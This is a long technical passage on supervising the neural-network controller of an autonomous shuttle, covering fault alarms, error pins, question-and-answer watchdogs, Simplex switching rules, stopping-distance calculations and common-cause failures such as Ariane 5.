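STMicroelectronics sorts alarms into critical and non-critical. A memory error that the error-correcting code can't repair is critical and resets the chip by default, whereas a one-bit error that the code has already repaired is non-critical and causes no reset. The grade also depends on where the error occurs. STMicroelectronics lists an uncorrectable error in the FlexRay unit, which exchanges messages on an in-vehicle network, as non-critical, presumably because the receiver can detect a corrupted message in other ways. The grade doesn't fully determine the reaction, since the loss of a clock signal is non-critical but still resets the chip by default.

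On one of its microcontrollers, Texas Instruments (2022) fixes the severity of each error in advance. Infineon leaves that choice to the customer and by default disables every reaction except the one to a watchdog time-out. With these defaults, an alarm that the shuttle's engineers forgot to configure would set its flag but send no warning.

The engineers might grade the shuttle's alarms like this:

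| Event | Grade | Confirmation | Signal to the supervising controller |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corrected one-bit memory error | Record | None, but count repeats | Entry in a regular report |
| Unfamiliar picture | Caution | Several frames | Message |
| Trajectory beyond the limit on sideways acceleration | Critical | None | Message and error pin |
| Uncorrectable error in the weights | Critical | None | Message and error pin |

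The first row includes a count because repeated corrections at one address suggest a permanent defect. With such a defect, a second flipped bit in the same word could not be corrected.

Alarms from learned monitors also need to include a confidence level. The command observer in *AI-Enabled Low-Level Signal Anomaly Detection in Virtualized Electronic Architectures for Autonomous Vehicles* grades its response by a single score that represents both an anomaly's severity and the confidence in it. A faint sign that the shuttle is about to mount the pavement could then get the same score as an almost certain but trivial throttle fluctuation. Separate scores for severity and confidence would let the supervising controller treat the two cases differently.

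### Filtering out passing glitches

Within its time limit, the shuttle can wait for at most five failing checks in a row before sending a warning. If successive frames were independent, waiting for all five would almost eliminate false warnings. At the earlier rate of 0.1% per check, or 72 false alarms an hour, the chance of five in a row would be 0.001⁵, or 10⁻¹⁵. The shuttle would then send one false warning in about 14 billion hours.

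But low sun or snow affects many frames in a row. Suppose that after one false alarm the next check also gives a false alarm with probability *r*. If the overall rate stays at 0.1%, the false alarms bunch into runs. New runs start 72 × (1 − *r*) times an hour, and a share *r*⁴ of them reach five checks:

false warnings per hour = 72 × (1 − *r*) × *r*⁴

| Chance that the next check also fails (*r*) | Runs of any length per hour | Runs of five or more per hour |
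|---|---|---|
| 0.1% (independent frames) | 72 | 0.00000000007 |
| 50% | 36 | 2.3 |
| 90% | 7.2 | 4.7 |
| 99% | 0.72 | 0.69 |

At 90%, the five-check filter removes only about a third of the false warnings, although it uses nearly all the spare time in the budget. The engineers can learn how much the filter really helps only by recording long drives without faults and counting the runs. Even then, a single value of *r* is a simplification, since a sensor glitch may last one frame and a snow shower may last ten minutes.

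An intermittent fault that appears in every second frame would never cause five failed checks in a row. A rule that requires three failures among the last five checks would catch this fault at the fifth check, after at most 250 ms, but would cause more false alarms.

Chip makers often filter by time instead. NXP's *Fault Collection and Control Unit (FCCU) Usage on S32V23x* (2020) describes an alarm state that the unit can enter after a non-critical fault, which gives the software time to repair the problem. If a timer runs out while the unit is still in this state, the unit moves to the fault state, where it can interrupt the processor and signal the fault outside the chip.

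Texas Instruments (2024) allows its TDA4 chips to interrupt their own processor and alert the external system at the same time, then withdraw the external signal if the recovery succeeds. For critical faults this order seems safer, because a failed repair doesn't delay the warning. A 100 ms repair attempt before the warning would use a fifth of the shuttle's 500 ms. For non-critical faults, waiting for the repair attempt before warning the supervising controller avoids a stream of mostly unnecessary warnings.

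### The error pin

The chip usually sends the external signal through an error pin, a contact reserved for reporting faults, which can signal only "fault" or "no fault". On the TDA3xx, the pin is high in normal operation and goes low on a fault. Dhande and colleagues describe a minimum low time, which the designers set long enough that the receiver won't treat the change as a glitch. Another fault during that time restarts it. The pin goes high again only after the minimum time has passed and the software has written a special key.

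NXP (2026) explains how to connect Infineon's microcontrollers to NXP's safety power chips, which power and supervise them. A resistor pulls the wire from the error pin towards the fault level, so a microcontroller that stops driving the pin counts as faulty. This suits Infineon's standby unit, which can only signal a fault by electrically disconnecting the error pins.

A short circuit to the "no fault" level is harder to detect. A signal that constantly toggles between high and low ought to expose it, but NXP's laboratory tests show that this depends on the receiver. The power chip has a filter time of between 4 and 8 microseconds and treats only a longer low as a fault:

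| Signal on the wire | Fault detected? |
|---|---|
| Toggling at 250 kHz, as intended | No fault present |
| Slowed to 110 kHz | Yes |
| Shorted to ground | Yes |
| Sped up to 1 MHz | No |
| Shorted to the supply voltage | No |

The receiver misses the last two because it detects only a long low and doesn't check that the signal is still toggling. This is a commercial example of the stuck warning line from the discussion of latent faults. NXP's remedy is to toggle the pin during start-up and confirm that the receiver registers the change. STMicroelectronics' *SR5 E1 line FCCU fault sources and reaction* requires a software test of the whole error reaction path at least once per trip. Texas Instruments provides a mode that forces the pin low for such tests. In this mode, the module can't report real faults in the normal way, so the shuttle should run the test while parked.

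An uncorrectable memory error in the shuttle shows how quickly the pin can work. One bit of a stored weight has already flipped, and now a second flips in the same word:

1. The network reads every weight for each trajectory, so the memory circuit finds the double error within 50 ms. The fault-collection unit latches the alarm and drives the error pin low.
2. The supervising controller registers the change by 60 ms. The pin needs only microseconds, so most of the 10 ms is spare.
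3. By 80 ms, the supervising controller has decided to brake.
4. By 280 ms, the brakes have responded, and the shuttle has travelled just under 4 metres since the second bit flipped.

This alarm needs no confirmation. Low sun can't make check bits disagree, and reading the word again would normally give the same result.

### Acknowledgement and escalation

If the warning is sent as a message, the supervising controller can confirm receipt by sending back the warning's number, which the pin doesn't allow. The message also needs the checksum and counter that protect the trajectories. The supervising controller should act on the first valid warning without waiting for the confirmation exchange to finish.

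If no acknowledgement arrives, the sender has to escalate. Infineon's *Safe application development for AURIX™ Application Kit TC3xx Safety* (2024) describes such an escalation inside a chip. A watchdog is a timer that the software must regularly reset. If it expires, the hardware interrupts the processor and starts a recovery timer. The software can use the remaining time for critical actions, and if it solves the problem, it stops the recovery timer. Otherwise the recovery timer runs out, resets the chip and activates the error pin.

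The shuttle's designers could copy this pattern between the two computers. The AI computer sends a caution and waits 10 ms for a reply. If none comes, it repeats the caution once, and if another 10 ms pass without a reply, it activates the pin. If the supervising controller still doesn't reply, either it or the connection has probably failed. Nothing would then catch the AI computer's next mistake, so it should stop the shuttle itself while its network is still working.

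### Why silence must count as a warning

A power failure can disable the AI computer, its fault-collection unit and the message link together, so the supervising controller has to treat the absence of signals as a fault. The simplest arrangement is a heartbeat, a short message sent at fixed intervals. If the AI computer sends one every 10 ms and the supervising controller tolerates one missing beat, it detects a fault about 20 ms after the last beat arrived.

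A heartbeat shows only that the part sending it is alive. A small timer circuit can go on sending beats while the driving program hangs. NXP's safety chips therefore set the microcontroller a small problem:

1. The safety chip generates a pseudo-random number.
2. The microcontroller reads it.
3. Both calculate an answer with the same formula.
4. The microcontroller sends its answer, and the safety chip compares the two.
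5. A wrong answer counts as an error, and so does one that arrives outside the permitted time. A correct, punctual answer starts the next round.

The permitted time is the second half of each period, and designers can set the period from 1 to 1,024 ms. For a 1 ms period, NXP recommends answering between 0.55 and 0.9 ms into the period to allow for inaccurate clocks. With the same proportions, a 50 ms period in the shuttle would allow an answer between 27.5 and 45 ms.

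An early answer counts as an error because a processor can also run too fast or skip steps, as the satellite accelerator with the corrupted counter did. The time window also catches the 1 MHz signal that went unnoticed on the error pin, if the same faulty clock makes the answers come too early. For the FS26, another of its safety chips, NXP recommends the simple watchdog for ASIL B and the question-and-answer version for ASIL D.

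Correct answers still don't show that the trajectory is right. Designers can make the answers somewhat more informative by having each stage contribute a part, from reading the camera to running the network and sending the trajectory, so that skipping a stage produces a wrong answer. But a network that overlooks a person in the snow still completes every stage on time. The monitors of the network's output need the same supervision, because a monitor that has frozen on "safe" looks exactly like a working one that has found no problem.

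The supervising controller needs a watchdog of its own. For the TC3xx, a microcontroller that could serve as the supervisor, Infineon requires an external device with a separate clock because some failures leave the chip unable to signal a fault. In Infineon's demonstration kit, a power chip does this job, but the kit comes in debug mode, in which the power chip ignores every fault. The user has to remove a resistor from the circuit board to turn debug mode off. Otherwise, a prototype shuttle built around such a board could pass months of driving tests with this protection disabled.

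### What a useful warning says

Once the error pin has announced that something is wrong, the message can give the details that the supervising controller needs to choose a response. For the memory error, it might contain:

| Field | Example | Use |
|---|---|---|
| Source | Weight memory of the driving network | Identifies the affected functions |
| Severity and confidence | Critical, certain | Sets the urgency |
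| Time of detection | 10:42:07.350 | Shows how much of the 500 ms may be left |
| Time of the last passed check | 10:42:07.300 | Shows which trajectories are suspect |
| Functions still trustworthy | Laser scanners, wheel-speed sensors, brakes | Tells the fallback controller what it can use |

The fourth row is easy to forget. If a memory test runs only every two seconds, a fault it finds now may have spoiled the last 40 trajectories. A warning with a single timestamp would make all but the newest trajectory look sound.

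The last row is the hardest to fill in. A computer that has just failed can't reliably determine what else still works, so the supervising controller should hold a table, prepared in advance by the engineers, of the functions that depend on each possible source of a fault. A fault in the weight memory leaves the laser scanners usable, but a fault in a shared power supply may disable them. With this table, the warning can identify the source by number alone. On the TDA3xx, for example, the Error Signaling Module monitors 128 numbered channels, and its registers identify the highest-priority pending alarm.

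Warnings must also cover faults outside the AI computer. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* summarises a proposed amendment to UN guidance on automated driving. The amendment names three kinds of fault: those that other vehicle systems report, those that trigger no warning signal but that a driver would notice, and those within the automated driving system itself. The shuttle has no driver to feel a wheel begin to wobble, so nothing will detect the wobble and send a warning unless the designers add a vibration check.

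### Satellite navigation as a model

A supervising controller that receives only the message "caution" cannot determine how wrong the AI controller might be. Aviation solved a similar problem for satellite navigation, where a position can be wrong even when the receiver works perfectly. There, integrity means how much a pilot can trust the position, including the system's ability to give a timely warning when it is unfit for use.

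The receiver continuously calculates a protection level, a bound that the current position error should almost never exceed. The alert limit is the largest error the current operation can tolerate. If the protection level exceeds the alert limit, the receiver warns the pilot, even though the true error may be small. The time to alert is the longest permitted delay between the position going out of tolerance and the warning.

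For satellite-guided approaches down to 200 feet (61 metres) above the runway, which pilots know as LPV-200, the limits follow from the standards of the International Civil Aviation Organization in Annex 10 to the Chicago Convention:

| Quantity | Value |
|---|---|
| Horizontal alert limit | 40 m |
| Vertical alert limit | 35 m |
| Maximum time to alert | 6 s |
| Permitted risk of an undetected dangerous error | 2 × 10⁻⁷ per approach |

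The last figure corresponds to one approach in five million. To calculate the vertical protection level, the receiver multiplies its estimate of the standard deviation, σ, by 5.33:

vertical protection level = 5.33 × σ

If σ is 4 metres, the protection level is 21.3 metres and the approach can continue. If σ rises to 7 metres because a satellite drops out, the protection level becomes 37.3 metres and the receiver issues a warning. For errors that follow a bell curve, the chance of exceeding 5.33 standard deviations in either direction is about one in ten million.

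The estimate of σ is trustworthy because ground stations receive signals from the same satellites the aircraft use. The stations' positions are precisely surveyed, so operators can measure the errors directly. The operators broadcast corrections and error bounds to aircraft, and warn them when a satellite becomes unusable.

The shuttle's designers could apply the scheme to its position in the lane. If the lane leaves 70 cm on either side of the vehicle, they might set the alert limit at 50 cm. The shuttle would drive on with a protection level of 30 cm, but with 60 cm the AI computer would send a warning. However, six seconds is far too long, because the shuttle covers 83 metres in that time. With three confirming checks, its budget allows 160 ms for detection and signalling.

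### Whether a learned model can supply such a bound

Engineers can train a network to output a standard deviation with each estimate, but multiplying it by 5.33 gives a valid bound only if the errors follow a bell curve even in extreme cases. A network that mistakes a tram rail for the lane marking might be 1 metre off while outputting a standard deviation of 5 cm. The error would be 20 standard deviations, which would be practically impossible if errors followed a bell curve.

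Conformal prediction avoids the assumption of a bell curve. The engineers collect *n* errors from test drives, sort them by size and choose the tolerated share of errors beyond the bound, α. The bound is then the error at position *k* in the sorted list:

*k* = (*n* + 1) × (1 − α), rounded up

With 999 errors and α = 1%, *k* is 990, so the 990th smallest error becomes the bound. If new errors arise under the same conditions as the recorded ones, at least 99% will fall within it on average.

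At 20 estimates a second, however, an error rate of 1% still allows up to 720 estimates an hour to fall outside the bound. To reach a rate of 2 × 10⁻⁷ per estimate, the engineers need about 5 million independent errors, because *k* must not exceed *n*. The shuttle produces that many estimates in 69 hours, but if only one frame every ten seconds counts as independent, they need nearly 14,000 hours of driving with a reference system that measures the true position.

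The guarantee is also an average over all conditions. Suppose 9% of the recorded frames come from snowy days. The bound could hold for 99.9% of the dry frames but only 90% of the snowy ones and still reach 99% overall. Separate bounds for snow and dry weather would help, but each needs its own data, and neither would cover a kind of weather the engineers never recorded.

The shuttle also has no equivalent of the ground stations, though its operator could build a modest one by placing markers at surveyed points along the route. The vehicle could then compare its estimated position with its true one every few hundred metres. That might support a credible bound on lane position, or on a similar quantity such as the distance from a runway centreline, which He and colleagues monitored. Pedestrians' positions are much harder to check because pedestrians don't stand at surveyed points, and if the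 network misses a pedestrian, there is no estimated position to bound.

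## How the supervising controller decides whether to intervene

To decide whether to stop the shuttle, the supervising controller needs its own test of whether the AI controller can safely keep driving for another moment. It cannot rely on warnings alone, because many are false and some mistakes trigger none.

### The Simplex architecture

This test is usually based on the Simplex architecture, which combines a capable but unproven controller, a simple fallback controller and a monitor that chooses between them. *Synergistic Simplex* (Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues, 2026) credits the idea to Lui Sha, one of the paper's authors. Engineers first used it to try out new, complex controllers on safety-critical machines, according to *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (Nesti, Salamini and colleagues, 2025).

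In the shuttle, the neural network is the capable controller, and the supervising controller contains the monitor. The engineers have to prove that the braking controller can stop the shuttle safely from certain states, and that the supervising controller will switch to it before the shuttle leaves those states. They don't have to prove that the network drives well. The tutorial *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) gives the practical reason for this arrangement, which is that methods for verifying new kinds of controller have historically arrived years or decades after the controllers. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues, 2026) recommends the same arrangement for machines that use large general-purpose models.

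### The switching rule

A monitor that intervenes only when the shuttle is about to touch something acts too late. A shuttle travelling at 50 km/h, 10 metres from a parked van, hasn't hit anything yet but can no longer stop in time. Forrai, Neelgundmath and colleagues, in *Runtime Safety Assurance of Autonomous Vehicles*, therefore separate the states that break no safety limit now from the smaller set in which the vehicle will stay safe under the fallback controller:

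S = {x : if the fallback controller takes over in state x, the machine never breaks a safety limit}

The state x includes the machine's position and speed and its distance from obstacles. Let R(x) be the set of all states that the machine could reach before the supervising controller's next decision. The switching rule is then:

leave the AI controller in charge if R(x) ⊆ S; otherwise intervene

The symbol ⊆ means that every state in R(x) is also in S, so the supervising controller intervenes if even one reachable state is outside S.

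At each decision, the supervising controller checks whether R(x) lies inside S. If so, the machine will still be in S at the next decision, whatever the AI controller does in between. If not, the supervising controller switches to the fallback controller immediately, while the machine is still in S and the fallback controller can still keep it safe. This reasoning fails if the machine starts outside S, if the engineers underestimate R(x), or if the fallback controller performs worse than they assumed.

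Engineers have several ways to apply the rule in real time. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) describes designs that reduce the rule to a formula in advance and others that calculate the reachable states while the machine runs, which takes much more computation. Some designs check a whole sequence of proposed commands and use a stored safe sequence if the check doesn't finish in time.

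### Two laboratory tests

Nesti and colleagues tested a Simplex design on an inverted pendulum, a rod that a motorised arm has to keep upright. A small neural network balanced the rod, with a conventional controller as the fallback. The researchers approximated S by an ellipsoid and reduced the pendulum's two angles and two angular speeds to a single index:

instability index = xᵀPx

P is a fixed matrix, chosen so that the index is 0 when the pendulum is balanced and 1 at the edge of the ellipsoid. The monitor ran every 2 milliseconds and switched to the fallback controller when the index reached 1. In one test, the network steered the pendulum towards instability after a strong push, and the fallback controller recovered it. Calculating the index took less than half a microsecond.

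This monitor checked only the current state x, not every state in R(x). Nesti and colleagues acknowledge that a guarantee requires predicting one step ahead, because one bad command could push the pendulum beyond recovery before the next check. They left out the prediction because computing time was limited and their ellipsoid was a cautious estimate of S, and they never saw the problem occur. This shortcut is reasonable on a laboratory bench, but the shuttle's engineers would have to show that their own margin is large enough to make up for the missing prediction.

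The researchers also tested a small wheeled rover in a corridor, using three zones based on laser distance measurements. The outer two zones limited its speed to 1.5 and 1 metres per second, and the innermost triggered a stop. When someone threw a cardboard box in front of the rover, the monitor triggered a stop within one 100-millisecond measurement cycle. The researchers then doubled the network's speed commands to simulate an attack. The zones slowed the rover where necessary, and it completed the course.

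These demonstrations show that the mechanism works, but they don't provide a failure rate. The researchers kept the side zones small to avoid needless stops in the narrow corridor, partly because the network could not command more than 1 metre per second, but the simulated attack removed that limit. A safety argument for the monitor shouldn't depend on a limit inside the controller it monitors.

### The shuttle's stopping distance

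The shuttle's supervising controller decides every 50 ms whether to intervene, so if it accepts a trajectory now, it can't intervene until 50 ms later. The earlier time budget allows 20 ms for the decision and 200 ms for the brakes, so braking begins 270 ms after the controller accepts the trajectory. The supervising controller makes this check itself, so the 10 ms for sending a warning doesn't apply.

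For a standing obstacle, the shuttle needs this much clear road:

*d* = *vT* + *aT*²/2 + (*v* + *aT*)² / (2*b*)

Here *v* is the speed, *T* is the time until braking begins, *a* is the acceleration that the AI controller may command before then, and *b* is the braking deceleration. This rule uses 4 m/s² for *b*, instead of the 5 m/s² used for firm braking in the earlier examples, because it must also hold on a wet road.

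At 50 km/h, or 13.9 metres per second, the shuttle covers 3.75 metres in 270 ms if its speed stays constant. It then needs 24.1 metres to stop, for a total of about 27.9 metres. If the AI controller accelerates at 2 m/s² during those 270 ms, the shuttle covers 3.82 metres, reaches 14.4 metres per second and needs another 26.02 metres to stop, for a total of 29.9 metres, rounded up. The supervising controller has to use the larger figure unless it can rule out acceleration by the AI controller.

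Forrai and colleagues use a fuller version of the formula, which adds a minimum gap and subtracts the distance a vehicle ahead travels while braking. If a car ahead is also moving at 50 km/h and can brake at 8 m/s², it travels 12.1 metres before it stops, so the shuttle needs a gap of only 17.8 metres.

The delay before braking is easy to leave out. Forrai and colleagues found a 0.3-second delay between an acceleration command and the vehicle's response, but omitted it from their later calculations because a predictor compensated for it. They also left the reaction time out of the distance formula to simplify it. A predictor can keep a control loop stable, but it can't make the brakes respond sooner. If the shuttle's engineers left out the 270 ms delay, the rule would require only 24.1 metres, and the shuttle could hit a standing obstacle at about 20 km/h.

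### How a warning changes the calculation

A warning can change what the supervising controller may assume about the road, the vehicle or the fallback controller. Suppose the laser scanners show 60 metres of clear road, and a short-range radar independently confirms the first 20 metres:

| Warning | Change in the calculation | Clear road confirmed | Clear road needed | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
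| None | None | 60 m | 29.9 m | Continue |
| Laser data unreliable | Use only the radar | 20 m | 29.9 m | Intervene |
| Laser data 400 ms old | Subtract the distance travelled since | 54.4 m | 29.9 m | Continue |
| Brakes weakened to 2 m/s² | Use the lower deceleration | 60 m | 55.9 m | Continue |
| Old laser data and weakened brakes | Make both changes | 54.4 m | 55.9 m | Intervene |

The last row shows why the supervising controller should recalculate the distance instead of looking up a fixed response to each warning. The shuttle can continue with either problem alone but not with both. The formula also gives the highest speed at which the rule would allow the shuttle to continue, which is just under 40 km/h with 20 metres of confirmed road.

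Warnings can also make S smaller by removing some of the fallback controller's options. In Forrai and colleagues' design, the fallback controller can change lanes to reach an emergency lane, but after a failure of sensing or localisation it can only make an emergency stop.

If the fallback controller fails, no state belongs to S, and switching to it would leave a broken controller driving the vehicle. In this case, Forrai and colleagues have the primary controller carry out the emergency manoeuvre. Similarly, the shuttle's AI computer stops the vehicle itself when the supervising controller doesn't reply.

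The supervising controller should intervene whenever it receives a critical, certain warning, such as an uncorrectable memory error, whatever the distance to any obstacle ahead. The stopping-distance formula covers only collisions with obstacles ahead, but a corrupted weight could also steer the shuttle onto the pavement.

### Filters and other forms of supervision

A command filter changes the AI controller's command only as much as safety requires, instead of replacing the controller. At each step, it calculates:

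*u* = the command closest to *u*ᴬᴵ that keeps the machine in S

Suppose the shuttle has 29 metres of clear road and the AI controller commands an acceleration of 2 m/s². The switching rule requires 29.9 metres, so a Simplex design would start braking. A filter could instead reduce the acceleration to about 1.1 m/s², which needs just under 29 metres. If the obstacle doesn't move, the filter will soon have to brake at 4 m/s² anyway. The filter is more useful behind a moving car, where a small reduction in speed may be enough.

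*Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* lists chattering, or rapid changes in the command, as a drawback of safety filters. Another option is to blend the two controllers' commands, but according to the paper, such designs are hard to certify formally. Blending can also be dangerous. If one controller steers left around a tree and the other steers right, the blended command may steer straight into it.

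Car makers used related monitoring in engine control long before they used neural networks. Their three-level concept works as follows:

1. The first level calculates the engine torque and controls the engine.
2. The second level separately calculates the permitted torque from inputs such as the accelerator pedal, compares it with the actual torque, and limits the engine if the actual torque is too high.
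3. The third level uses a separate monitoring chip to test the processor with questions and answers, and cuts engine power if the processor fails the test.

The third level resembles the question-and-answer watchdog that checks the shuttle's processor. The second level is harder to transfer to an AI controller because an accelerator pedal gives a simple measure of the permitted torque, but the shuttle has no comparable measure of the permitted trajectory. Reducing engine power is also usually safe, whereas a sudden stop in a traffic lane may not be.

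The aviation standard ASTM F3269 uses runtime assurance to limit the behaviour of complex functions. A monitor switches from the complex function to a simpler recovery function when the aircraft approaches a safety limit. Because an aircraft can't stop in the air, it may need several recovery functions, such as climbing to avoid terrain and turning to avoid another aircraft. The designers must decide which recovery function takes priority if both hazards occur together.

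ISO/IEC TR 5469 includes detection mechanisms for switching, supervision functions that keep behaviour within constraints, and redundancy with diverse components. Simplex fits the description of switching, and command filters and torque limits fit that of constraints.

| Approach | When it intervenes | What it does | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simplex | The machine could leave S before the next decision | Switches to the fallback controller | A cautious estimate of S causes needless interventions |
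| Command filter | The proposed command would take the machine out of S | Changes the command as little as possible | The command can change rapidly |
| Three-level engine monitoring | The torque is too high, or the processor fails a test | Limits or cuts engine power | It needs a simple way to calculate the permitted output |
| Aviation runtime assurance | The aircraft approaches a safety limit | Switches to a recovery function | Recovery functions can conflict |

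### Reducing needless interventions

A cautious rule can keep a vehicle safe and still make it nearly useless. Bansal and colleagues try to reduce this problem in an earlier design called Perception Simplex. Its safety layer uses a lidar algorithm without a neural network, which is guaranteed to detect an obstacle of height *y* at distance *x* if:

*y* ≥ *kx* + *b*

The values of *k* and *b* depend on the sensor and the algorithm. If *k* were 0.01 and *b* were 0.1 metres, the guarantee would cover a person lying down, 30 centimetres high, only within 20 metres. The shuttle would then have to stay below 40 km/h wherever it had to allow for such a person.

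Perception Simplex makes an emergency stop whenever the AI controller misses an obstacle that the safety layer considers critical. Synergistic Simplex first sends the violated constraint to the AI controller and lets it calculate a new trajectory. The safety layer switches to the fallback only if it finds that the new trajectory is also unsafe. In the nuPlan driving simulator, the vehicle completed its route in 29 of 39 runs (74%). For the shuttle, another 50 ms cycle would add about 1.1 metres to the required distance, so the supervising controller would have to request a new trajectory at about 31 metres rather than 29.9.

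The design also lets the safety layer use the AI controller's lane detection. The safety layer brakes for an obstacle in the vehicle's own lane, releases the throttle for one in a neighbouring lane and ignores obstacles farther away. The researchers tested this in the CARLA simulator with ten runs per configuration. The AI controller's commands came from earlier runs without obstacles, so it always behaved as if the road were clear:

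| Design | Collisions, obstacle in lane | Routes completed, obstacle in neighbouring lane |
|---|---|---|
| AI controller alone | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Perception Simplex | 0 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
| With lane detection | 0 of 10 | 7 of 10 |

The improvement from one completed route to seven is large, but the test conditions were easy. The obstacles stood still, the weather was clear, and the researchers assumed that the sensors and lane detection worked correctly. The lidar delivered only two measurements a second, so the gap between measurements was as long as the shuttle's entire fault-tolerant time interval of 500 ms.

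Bansal and colleagues allow the safety layer to use an AI function only if that function and the monitored obstacle detector don't depend on each other's outputs. The two can still fail for the same reason. In their experiment, one neural network detected both lanes and obstacles using the same sensors, so low sun could disrupt both.

Their formulas show the consequence when both have failed. Let *f*₁ be the chance that the lane error alone leads to a dangerous command, *f*₂ the chance that the missed obstacle does so if nothing stops it, and *f*₃ the chance that the lane error also misleads the safety layer:

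failure chance without shared lane data = *f*₁

failure chance with shared lane data = *f*₁ + *f*₂*f*₃(1 − *f*₁)

With *f*₁ = 10%, *f*₂ = 80% and *f*₃ = 50%, sharing the lane data raises the chance from 10% to 46%. The researchers describe the extra risk as marginal and say that their guarantee doesn't cover this double failure. But how much the risk matters depends on how often both functions fail together, which they did not measure.

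### Commands that are safe but wrong

The switching rule can accept a trajectory that causes no collision but takes the shuttle past a stop where passengers are waiting, or into a closed street. Tsai and Hariri (2026), in *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving*, extend the rule to reject such trajectories. Their monitor predicts the results of a command several steps ahead and rejects it if the vehicle would become unsafe, enter a forbidden area, or be unable to reach its checkpoints and destination with the remaining fuel.

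Tests in a driving simulator used deliberately faulty commands and 108 runs per method. The vehicle completed its mission in about 44% of runs without supervision and in 73% with the new monitor. A Simplex monitor that considered only driving safety also reached 44%. As expected, it detected none of the mission faults, because it had no information about the mission.

The number of predicted steps made a large difference. The researchers measured needless rejections in separate runs without faults:

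| Steps predicted | Missions completed | Fallback activations per run | Feasible commands rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 52% | 16.8 | 1% |
| 2 | 54% | 15.4 | 2% |
| 4 | 72% | 5.2 | 8% |
| 6 | 73% | 5.5 | 11% |
| 8 | 73% | 5.5 | 2% |

With short predictions, the monitor intervened too late and therefore more often. The last column is less reliable. The mission success rates in the fault-free runs are all multiples of one sixth, which suggests that the researchers did very few of those runs for each setting, so the drop from 11% to 2% could be due to chance.

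The fallback controller had taken over in all 30 missions that still failed, and 24 of these failures involved driving safety. Tsai and Hariri attribute most of the failures to the limited abilities of the fallback controller, which follows the lane and slows down. The monitor's own rule may also have contributed, because it checks whether the AI controller's command would lead to a violation but not whether the fallback controller could still recover from the states along the way. The switching rule requires that second check because the fallback controller may no longer be able to prevent a crash when the monitor predicts it.

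### Returning control to the AI controller

After an intervention, the machine may soon be back in S. If the supervising controller then returned control immediately, the AI controller could repeat the same mistake and trigger another intervention. Measurement noise alone could also cause repeated switching. If the laser distance reading fluctuates between 29 and 31 metres, a single limit of 29.9 metres could make the shuttle switch controllers up to 20 times a second. Rapid switching is uncomfortable, and it can make a machine unstable even if each controller is stable on its own.

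The usual remedy is hysteresis, which means using a stricter limit for returning control than for taking it away. In the pendulum experiment, the fallback controller took over when the instability index reached 1 and kept control until the index fell below 0.1. Because the index grows with the square of the deviation, the deviation had to fall to less than a third of its value at the switch.

The shuttle could switch to the fallback controller at 29.9 metres and return control to the AI only after it has measured at least 45 metres of clear road for three seconds. The engineers can also limit how many times the shuttle returns control. After three interventions in ten minutes, for example, the AI controller probably has a lasting problem, and the shuttle should stay under the fallback controller until someone has examined it.

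If the intervention followed a fault, distance alone isn't enough to justify returning control to the network. After a memory error, the AI computer should reload the weights and pass a self-test before it drives again. The network's trajectory should also start from the shuttle's present speed and steering angle, because a trajectory planned for 50 km/h could cause a jolt if the network regains control at 20 km/h. Nesti and colleagues required a person to approve the return of control after the rover's emergency stops.

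### Whether the two controllers fail independently

The benefit of a supervising controller depends on how rarely it fails together with the AI controller. Suppose the AI controller makes a dangerous mistake every 100 hours and the supervising controller misses one in 1,000 of them. If the failures are independent, a mistake gets through every 100,000 hours. If 1% of the AI controller's mistakes have a cause that also disables the supervising controller, a mistake gets through about every 9,100 hours. Common causes would then account for most of the remaining risk, and improving the supervising controller's algorithm would hardly help.

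*Certifiable State Integrity Should Be Built from Local Validity, Not Global Scale* (2026) stresses that drawing the two controllers as separate boxes doesn't make them independent. Engineers also have to examine shared sensors, power supplies, processors, communication links, timing and memory. If both of the shuttle's controllers use the same speed sensor, and it reads 30 km/h when the true speed is 50 km/h, the supervising controller calculates a stopping distance of 12.2 metres instead of 29.9 and intervenes much too late, even though it applies the rule correctly.

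Nesti and colleagues' two designs, one for a pendulum and one for a rover, separated the AI controller from the supervising functions to different degrees. Both ran the controller and the supervising functions on one chip, using a hypervisor, a program that keeps software environments apart. This protects the supervising functions from many software faults and attacks, but not from the loss of the chip's power supply. The pendulum design used two different operating systems. The rover design used the same versions of Linux and of the ROS 2 robotics software in both environments, so one bug could affect both. Nesti and colleagues reported occasional unexpected behaviour from ROS 2.

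The first flight of the European Space Agency's Ariane 5 rocket, on 4 June 1996, is an example of a common-cause failure. About 40 seconds after the flight sequence began, the rocket veered off course, broke up and exploded. ESA's *Ariane 501* (1996) reports that the rocket's two inertial reference systems, which measured its orientation and movement, failed at the same time.

One system was the backup for the other, but both had the same hardware and software. A value related to horizontal velocity became too large for a 16-bit integer, which can't hold a number above 32,767. Both systems hit this error and shut down. The main computer then read diagnostic data as flight data and swung the engine nozzles sharply to one side. The faulty calculation belonged to an alignment function that served no purpose after lift-off. No hardware had broken, so adding a third identical system wouldn't have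 helped.

A Simplex design is less exposed to this kind of failure because the fallback controller differs from the AI controller. The protection is incomplete if both controllers use the same clock or the same library for converting coordinates. Building everything twice in different ways is expensive, so engineers should start with the parts the switching rule depends on: speed, distance to obstacles, time and braking.

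ESA's *The Inquiry Board's Recommendations* calls for switching off the alignment function immediately after lift-off, running no software in flight unless it is needed, and never allowing a sensor to stop sending its best available data. The shuttle can follow this advice and still treat silence as a fault, provided the sensor clearly marks doubtful data. Zheng and colleagues similarly want components to report an "unknown" or degraded status when their assumptions no longer hold. On Ariane 5, a status that the main computer could recognise might have prevented it from steering by diagnostic data.

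### How further training can weaken a monitor

A monitor can become less effective even if nobody changes it. In *Impact of Machine Learning on Safety Monitors*, Terrosi, Strigini and Bondavalli (2022) simulated a car driven by a neural network at up to 50 km/h, with a separate lidar monitor that triggered emergency braking. They saved the network at five stages of training and tested each version in 2,400 scenarios with and without the monitor. The monitor's coverage was the share of the network's crashes that it prevented.

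With ordinary traffic, coverage fell from 76% for the second version to 57% for the fifth. With twice as many vehicles, the drop was large enough to make the complete car less safe:

| Measure, with twice as many vehicles | Second version | Fifth version |
|---|---|---|
| Crashes per kilometre without the monitor | 0.69 | 0.51 |
| Crashes prevented by the monitor | 75% | 60% |
| Crashes per kilometre with the monitor | 0.173 | 0.204 |

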